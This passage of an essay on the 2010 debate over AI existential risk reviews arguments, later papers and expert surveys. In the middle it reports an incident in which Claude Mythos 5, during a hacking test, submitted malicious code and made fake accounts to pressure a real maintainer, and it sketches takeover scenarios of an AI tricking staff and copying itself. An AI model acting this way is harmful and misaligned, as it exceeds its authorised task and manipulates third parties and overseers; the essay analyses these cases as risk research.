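Finally, Kruel expected most AGI projects to fail at self-improvement long before their limits mattered. He was probably right, and that is a reason not to panic about any particular project. If one project in 100 achieves dangerous self-improvement, and nine in ten of those lack a working limit, then any given project has a 0.9 per cent chance of ending in disaster. The case for leaving Goertzel alone rests on that figure. But the Scary Idea is about the first project to succeed, which would have a 90 per cent chance of ending in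 disaster.

### Would a clever AI understand what people meant?

pjeby imagined an AI told to make humanity happy and taught that happy people smile a lot. It might alter everyone's face surgically into a permanent smile. Kruel objected that an AI able to do this would have had to learn a great deal about people, and he could not believe that it would understand so much and still miss what they meant.

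This is a strong objection to pjeby's example, which needs a machine that is excellent at surgery but very bad at interpreting a sentence. Other readers gave a better version of the argument. topynate expected any AI that was not completely ignorant to know what people dislike, and thought it would do harm because "it cares more about something else". nshepperd made the same point about a paperclip maker, which can reason about human goals as well as anyone but whose own goals give it no reason to adopt them.

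In 2010 nobody could test whether a machine's understanding would restrain it, but an incident in July 2026 provides some evidence. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing the hacking skills of Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 by asking it to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. In 9 of 43 runs the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the worst case it submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. AISI (2026) reported that this caused no real-world harm.

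In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed that attack in a simulation. They edited the model's summary of its earlier work to add evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test, then let the model continue. Separately, they asked it about the maintainer and about what the test allowed. After about four additions, it answered more often than not that an attack would harm a real person and was not allowed. Even after 16 additions, it still attacked in every run. Five of the six other models they compared also often attacked despite saying that an attack would do harm, though for some the mismatch between answers and actions depended on how the question was worded.

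So a model can give the right answer when someone asks and still not act on it, which counts against Kruel's objection. Nobody had told Mythos 5 to create fake accounts, either. But the replay does not quite show a machine that understands and does not care, because the model may have failed to use what it knew. While attacking, it often reasoned, on poor grounds, that the maintainer was simulated, and often it did not consider harm at all. It was also pursuing its assigned task in a hacking test with Anthropic's usual safeguards switched off, so the results are little evidence of how often models would do this in ordinary use, and no evidence about a takeoff.

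One result partly supports Kruel. When Järviniemi and colleagues also added a section with the words DO NOT ATTACK, the model attacked in only 3 of 25 runs, so a plain limit usually worked. But it still failed in 12 per cent of runs, and PeterisP had thought even a 1 to 5 per cent chance of a faulty limit unacceptable for a machine that might cause human extinction.

### What could it do without nanotechnology?

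Kruel doubted that an AGI could get the hardware it would need to become superhuman. He argued that without advanced nanotechnology it could not make its own chips, so it would depend on "the whole economy of the world". Taking over home computers would not help much, because a program written for a supercomputer may need faster connections between processors than the internet can provide.

Luke Stebbing thought an AI with human-level ability would be dangerous enough. He imagined a brilliant sociopath running as a program on the computers of 2010. It tricks the staff into giving it internet access, copies itself onto thousands of machines and gains a hold over critical infrastructure before it starts work on robots. JamesAndrix noted that anyone with a credit card could already rent computing power from Amazon. pjeby pointed out that people still fell for email scams, so an AI would not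 need a superhuman mind to persuade them to help.

The hardware objection is therefore a better argument against a fast rise to superintelligence than against the danger as a whole. It would be stronger if each copy of the first AGI needed a whole supercomputer, as Kruel expected, because few machines could run one. An AI that depended on people for chips and electricity would also have a reason to keep them alive, at least until it could replace them.

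pjeby had a general answer to objections of this kind. There are many routes from intelligence to power, he wrote, so finding a weakness in one of them does not defeat the argument. If there were ten independent routes and each had a 5 per cent chance of working, the chance that at least one worked would be about 40 per cent. But if Kruel's doubts cut each chance to 1 per cent, the total would fall to below 10 per cent. The routes are not independent either, as all of them need an AI with a motive to use them. Kruel's objections could therefore matter a good deal without closing off any route completely.

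Kruel also asked why nanotechnology was not itself the more likely, and therefore bigger, risk if an AI would need it to destroy the world. pjeby replied that if the term included all forms of bioengineering, "then it probably is". AI differed, he said, because its developers were less aware of the danger. He compared them to people building a nuclear power plant without knowing where critical mass lay, with engineers who thought critical mass was science fiction. That could justify spending more on AI safety than the size of the risk alone would suggest. But pjeby, who had written the thread's most popular argument that AI was dangerous, did not clearly rank AI as the biggest risk, and Kruel had asked the institute to justify that ranking.

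### The silence in the sky

Kruel had called the Fermi paradox the only available evidence on the question. Later in *What I would like the SIAI to publish* he quoted a sharper version of his argument. If something regularly destroys civilisations before they spread through space, it must do so without leaving visible traces. An unfriendly AI that covered planets in paperclips would be visible, so it cannot be the cause.

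That argument is reasonable, but it does not show that AI is safe. A friendly AI might spread just as visibly as an unfriendly one, so the empty sky is equally consistent with nine in ten AGIs being unfriendly or only one in ten. It suggests only that few civilisations within view have built an expanding AI of any kind.

The commenter timtyler questioned Kruel's premise that life is not unique. He noted that astronomers had found no micro-organisms of independent origin on other planets. The less evidence there is that life starts easily, the less need there is for a later catastrophe to explain why we see no other civilisations. A high average estimate of the number of civilisations does not make their absence surprising either. Someone who thinks the visible universe is equally likely to hold a million other civilisations or none expects half a million on average, but should still give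 a 50 per cent chance to seeing none.

The argument does have some force for readers who are sure that civilisations are common. They should worry more about dangers that leave no trace visible from a distance, such as wars and epidemics. Even then, the silence is evidence only against AIs that expand. An AI that killed its makers and then stopped, because its goal was limited or it had nothing further to do, would leave the sky just as empty.

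## Was the requested analysis ever published?

The institute explained its case more fully after 2010, but its main attempts still lacked the formulas and probabilities Kruel had asked for. The closest match came from outside the institute in 2021, when the philosopher Joe Carlsmith divided the case for worrying about AI into six premises and assigned a probability to each.

### The institute's attempts

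In 2011 Luke Muehlhauser, who became the institute's executive director later that year, argued on LessWrong that it should publish in mainstream journals, partly because donors and academics would take it more seriously. He soon gave the opposite case in *Reasons for SIAI to not publish in mainstream journals* (2011). He wrote that articles on websites seemed to have more influence than the same work in journals, that journal papers took a lot of time and money, and that reviewers disliked novelty. He added that it was easier to work with established academics and influence them, as Shulman was doing.

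One reader replied that peer review improves papers and stops authors from misrepresenting other people's work. This dispute was about where to publish. Kruel had already said he did not need numbers fit for peer review, so a page on the institute's own website would have met his request.

In May 2012 Holden Karnofsky, who co-ran GiveWell and had more influence over donors than Kruel, made a similar complaint. His *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (Karnofsky 2012) explained why GiveWell did not recommend the institute. He had to write his own summary of the institute's argument, and he thought the argument was too vague to refute properly.

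Karnofsky did give his own estimate. He put the chance of a disastrous outcome above 90 per cent even if the institute built an AGI with a formal argument for its friendliness and 100 of the world's most able people had checked the argument. He reasoned that complex plans usually fail if nobody can test them first. Kruel had asked whether a provably safe AGI is possible. If Karnofsky was right, a proof of safety would lower the risk by less than ten percentage points, even if an AGI without one were certain to be catastrophic.

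Karnofsky also thought the institute had overlooked a safer kind of AI, which he called a tool. Google Maps, for example, compares routes and displays the best one, but it does not drive the car. An agent, by contrast, carries out the action it has chosen. He expected AGI to be a tool by default, since nearly all software was. One objection was that people would build agents anyway to get ahead of their rivals. Karnofsky replied that anyone so reckless would ignore friendliness theory too.

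Yudkowsky answered that a safe tool is not much easier to design than a safe agent. Another reader pointed out that people might follow a tool's complicated plan without understanding what the plan would do. Karnofsky's expectation about the default also looks wrong now, since AI companies sell models that act on their own, including the Claude model in AISI's hacking test. But his complaint about the institute's writing was sound. Muehlhauser, who read a draft, generally agreed that the objections were either correct or "incorrect but not addressed by SI in clear argumentative writing".

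Muehlhauser went further in *A Scholarly AI Risk Wiki* (2012), which proposed about 110 articles by selected authors. He wrote that most research on AI risk had "never been written up in any form" and was in the heads and private documents of people like Yudkowsky, Bostrom and Shulman. Anyone who wanted a clear picture had to read several books and hundreds of articles and posts, work out the missing steps, and then spend dozens of hours talking to the experts. He quoted Chris Hallquist, a writer who had tried to write about the debate with Hanson that Yudkowsky had told Kruel to read in August 2010. Hallquist found that Yudkowsky's points were "not clearly articulated at all".

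Muehlhauser's rough figures for the proposal add up to $462,000 over two years, most of it for part-time researchers and writers, which gives some idea of what a thorough answer would have cost. That lends some weight to steven0461's question about what the institute would have to give up, although Kruel had asked for one paper rather than 110 articles. One reader would have preferred that the staff just write up their unpublished ideas as posts or papers. Muehlhauser replied that Shulman was already putting some of them on his blog, but he did not mention the calculations Shulman had promised Kruel.

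### Two partial answers

Kaj Sotala, who did paid work for the institute, made a more direct attempt in a 2012 draft, *Concepts are Difficult, and Unfriendliness is the Default*. Goertzel had complained that the institute kept talking about randomly chosen minds, which nobody planned to build. Sotala accepted this and addressed the harder case of an AGI with a roughly human-like design and friendly-looking goals, raised carefully by its makers.

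Sotala's argument assumes that people will eventually lose control of the AGI's behaviour. After that, it will do what they want only if its goals rest on the same concepts as theirs. But nobody can fully define even everyday concepts, and a machine without human instincts would probably learn slightly different ones. Its makers could not inspect those concepts well enough to notice the differences. Sotala thought small differences could be disastrous, and that an AGI with an unusual concept of time might destroy humanity even if it had understood nearly everything else.

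Kruel repeated his 2010 objection that a clever AGI would work out what its makers had meant. Sotala answered that an AGI does not interpret its programming, just as a hungry person does not ask what purpose hunger evolved to serve.

That is a good reply to Kruel, but it does not support the claim that small differences are likely to be disastrous. People's concepts also differ slightly, yet people usually cooperate. Sotala would have to show that great power makes the same differences much more dangerous, and how probable that is. He gave no probabilities. One reader felt he had taken an informal discussion and numbered the paragraphs. Sotala said that he would return to the draft eventually, but that the institute had so far preferred him to work on other things.

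The most mathematical attempt was Yudkowsky's *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), which the institute published under its new name, MIRI. The paper examines whether each improvement an AI makes to itself would enable enough further improvement to keep the process going. Yudkowsky introduces the question with the example of the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in 1942. In a reactor, *k* is the average number of new neutrons that result from each neutron. The reaction dies out if *k* is below 1 and grows if it is above 1.

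Fermi's reactor had a *k* of 1.0006 and doubled its output every two minutes. The output grew that slowly only because a small share of the neutrons arrived late. If *k* had been 1.0006 without counting the late neutrons, the output would have doubled every tenth of a second. Similarly, an AI that has to wait for new chip factories might improve slowly, while one that can rewrite its own software or take over more servers might improve very fast.

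Yudkowsky then compares three views. If *k* is below 1, each improvement makes the next so much harder that progress fizzles out. If it is slightly above 1, AI speeds up the world economy but people have some time to react, which is roughly the view he attributes to Hanson. If it is far above 1, there is a hard takeoff. He favours the last view, partly because the step from *Homo erectus* to modern humans did not take ten times as long as the step before it, which suggests that evolution did not need exponentially more effort for each gain in intelligence. He admits that this is a very simplified version of the argument.

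He does not calculate a value of *k* for AI. Instead he proposes three steps for other researchers:

1. Turn each view into curves that relate investment to results, and state which historical facts would rule out which curves.
2. Put the views in a common format, with a table of which assumptions lead to which outcomes.
3. Give the possible curves probabilities, revise these in light of the evidence, and test how much the answer changes under different assumptions.

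The third step would produce something like Kruel's calculator for the speed of takeoff. Yudkowsky thought the project was about the size of a doctoral thesis and expected it to give only rough answers to a few questions. He wrote that a formal result in favour of a hard takeoff would do little for him, because informal arguments had already convinced him, but he hoped it would make the idea easier for newcomers to approach. The institute may have taken so long to produce anything like this partly because Yudkowsky, its leading thinker, did not need it to make his own decisions.

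Even a finished version would cover only part of Kruel's request. Yudkowsky notes that a hard takeoff could turn out well or badly depending on the AI's goals, so the paper contains little about the size of the danger and does not compare it with other risks. In the comments on his announcement, *New report* (2013), one reader said most of the paper read like a blog post and asked who the intended audience was.

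Yudkowsky also mentions that he and Shulman were trying to work out why their median estimates for the arrival of advanced AI were 45 years apart. A median estimate is the date by which someone thinks AI is as likely as not to have arrived. He doesn't give either date. Two of the institute's own thinkers had evidently compared estimates and found a disagreement worth investigating, which is a good argument for the exercise Kruel had proposed.

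### What Kruel did himself

In 2011 Kruel began emailing AI researchers questions about the risk. AI Impacts' *Kruel AI Interviews* counts 37 experts who answered. He asked for the probability of human extinction from "badly done" AI, by which he meant an AGI that can modify itself and is not provably non-dangerous. That definition is close to Goertzel's condition, so the question tested the Scary Idea fairly directly.

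Most respondents seem to have found extinction implausible. Pat Hayes answered "Zero" and called the idea ludicrous, Brandon Rohrer put the chance below 1 per cent, and Peter Gacs put it near 1 per cent. Michael Dyer, an exception, was certain that humans would lose their dominance and thought they would survive only if their "robot masters" chose to keep some of them.

Twenty respondents also gave full estimates of when human-level AI would arrive. Their median answers were a 10 per cent chance by 2025, 50 per cent by 2035 and 90 per cent by 2070. Many of these experts expected human-level AI fairly soon, and the low extinction figures suggest they disagreed with the institute mainly about what would happen afterwards.

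One LessWrong reader complained that Kruel did not understand the institute's claims and presented them to researchers as a wacky list with no connecting argument. Kruel replied that he had asked for feedback on his questions, and that Muehlhauser had listed the project among useful things volunteers could do. The complaint was partly fair, because the email reproduced in LessWrong's *Interview series on risks from AI* offers further reading but makes no case for the danger. The answers are therefore better evidence of what researchers thought before hearing the argument than of what they would have thought afterwards. Kruel had found some support for his claim that AI scientists mostly disagreed with the institute, but he had not explained why informed critics disagreed.

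AI Impacts later ran interviews better suited to that question. The interviewers also asked researchers for a probability of extinction, this time by 2100, but spent most of the interviews discussing which evidence for the risk the researchers found convincing.

Kruel's most systematic work was *Risks from AI and Charitable Giving*, which he wrote in reply to a reader's request for a compact statement of the institute's case. For a hard takeoff, he listed five premises that must all hold. Fast self-improvement has to be logically possible, physically possible and economically feasible. It has to be the default result of creating an AGI, and people have to develop AGI quickly. He then wrote the probability of a takeoff as the probability that all five are true:

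P(FOOM) = P(P1 ∧ P2 ∧ P3 ∧ P4 ∧ P5)

The claim that the institute was the best choice for a donor depended on four more premises: that it could solve the friendly AI problem, would not increase the risk from AI, would not cause something worse than extinction, and was worth funding at that time.

This is the kind of formula Kruel had asked for, but he did not fill it in, and it is easy to misuse. Anything economically feasible must also be physically and logically possible, so the first three premises together are exactly as likely as the third alone. A reader who gives each of them 80 per cent and multiplies will get 51 per cent, when the right answer is 80. The formula for donors has a different problem. A charity can be the best choice even if it is unlikely to succeed, because a small chance of preventing a huge disaster may be worth more than a good chance of preventing a small one.

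Some readers welcomed the post anyway, and one thought it set a new standard for scepticism about the institute. Another gave the best short answer to Kruel's question about other risks, arguing that a friendly AI could help prevent most other disasters, so it might be the most valuable project even if unfriendly AI was not the greatest danger. That is true only if the work has a reasonable chance of success, which Karnofsky and Kruel both doubted.

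Kruel said in the same discussion that he had never objected to people studying the risk. He wrote that he would not have criticised the institute if it had said only that AI might be dangerous and that someone should evaluate the danger carefully.

### The closest match

Carlsmith wrote *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) for Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds work on AI safety. He considers AI systems that outperform the best humans at important tasks such as research, and make and carry out plans based on a realistic understanding of the world. He estimates the probability of six claims about the period up to 2070. Each estimate assumes that the earlier claims are true, so multiplying the estimates gives the probability that all six are true.

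| Premise | Carlsmith's estimate | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| People can build such systems at a feasible cost | 65% | 65% |
| They have strong incentives to do so | 80% | 52% |
| Systems that do not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than attractive systems that do | 40% | 21% |
| Some of the systems people deploy seek power in ways that do great damage | 65% | 14% |
| This grows until humans have permanently lost power | 40% | 5% |
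| The loss of power is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5% |

Carlsmith raised his overall estimate to more than 10 per cent in 2022. Readers can also calculate a total from their own numbers. For example, someone who gives the third and fifth premises 60 per cent each instead of 40 gets a total of almost 12 per cent.

These figures also allow a rough check of the Scary Idea. If the first three premises are true, people have good reason to build powerful AI, and safe designs are much harder to make than dangerous ones. Even then, Carlsmith's original numbers imply only a 25 per cent chance of catastrophe, which is frightening but well short of "very probably".

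The main objection to this method is that a long list of premises tends to produce a low probability. Yudkowsky calls this the multiple-stage fallacy. People often hesitate to give any step a probability close to 100 per cent, and they forget to raise their estimates for later steps to account for the earlier ones having come true. They may also leave out routes to disaster that skip some of the steps.

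Abram Demski, a doctoral student whom Kruel interviewed, noticed himself doing something similar. He imagined an AGI with long-term goals of its own, no social upbringing, access to spare computers on the internet, a goal very bad for humans and no equally capable rivals. He multiplied his guesses for the probability of each condition and got 0.045 per cent, which he raised to 0.1 per cent to allow for other routes. This was much lower than his earlier estimates, and he wondered whether he had just looked for factors that would reduce the risk and multiplied them together.

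The same method can make the danger look large if someone lists the conditions for survival instead. If humanity needs five things to go right, and each has an 80 per cent chance if the earlier ones have gone right, the chance of survival is only 33 per cent. A good check on Carlsmith's calculation is therefore to do it in both directions and see whether the answers agree.

Carlsmith does not rank AI against other dangers, the comparison that mattered most to Kruel. The philosopher Toby Ord had done so in *The Precipice* (2020), putting the risk of existential catastrophe over the next century at about 1 in 10 from AI, 1 in 30 from engineered pandemics, and 1 in 1,000 each from nuclear war and climate change. But these are Ord's overall judgements, and he gives no formula for recalculating them. Kruel had asked for both a ranking like Ord's and a calculation like Carlsmith's.

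Prominent people still give figures without showing how they reached them. *Does AI pose an existential risk?*, published by The Conversation, quotes the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of a 10 to 20 per cent chance that AI will cause human extinction within three decades. Three of the five experts interviewed for the article said that AI did not pose an existential risk. Five people are far too few to show what the field believes, but their disagreement shows that Kruel's question about informed disagreement is still open.
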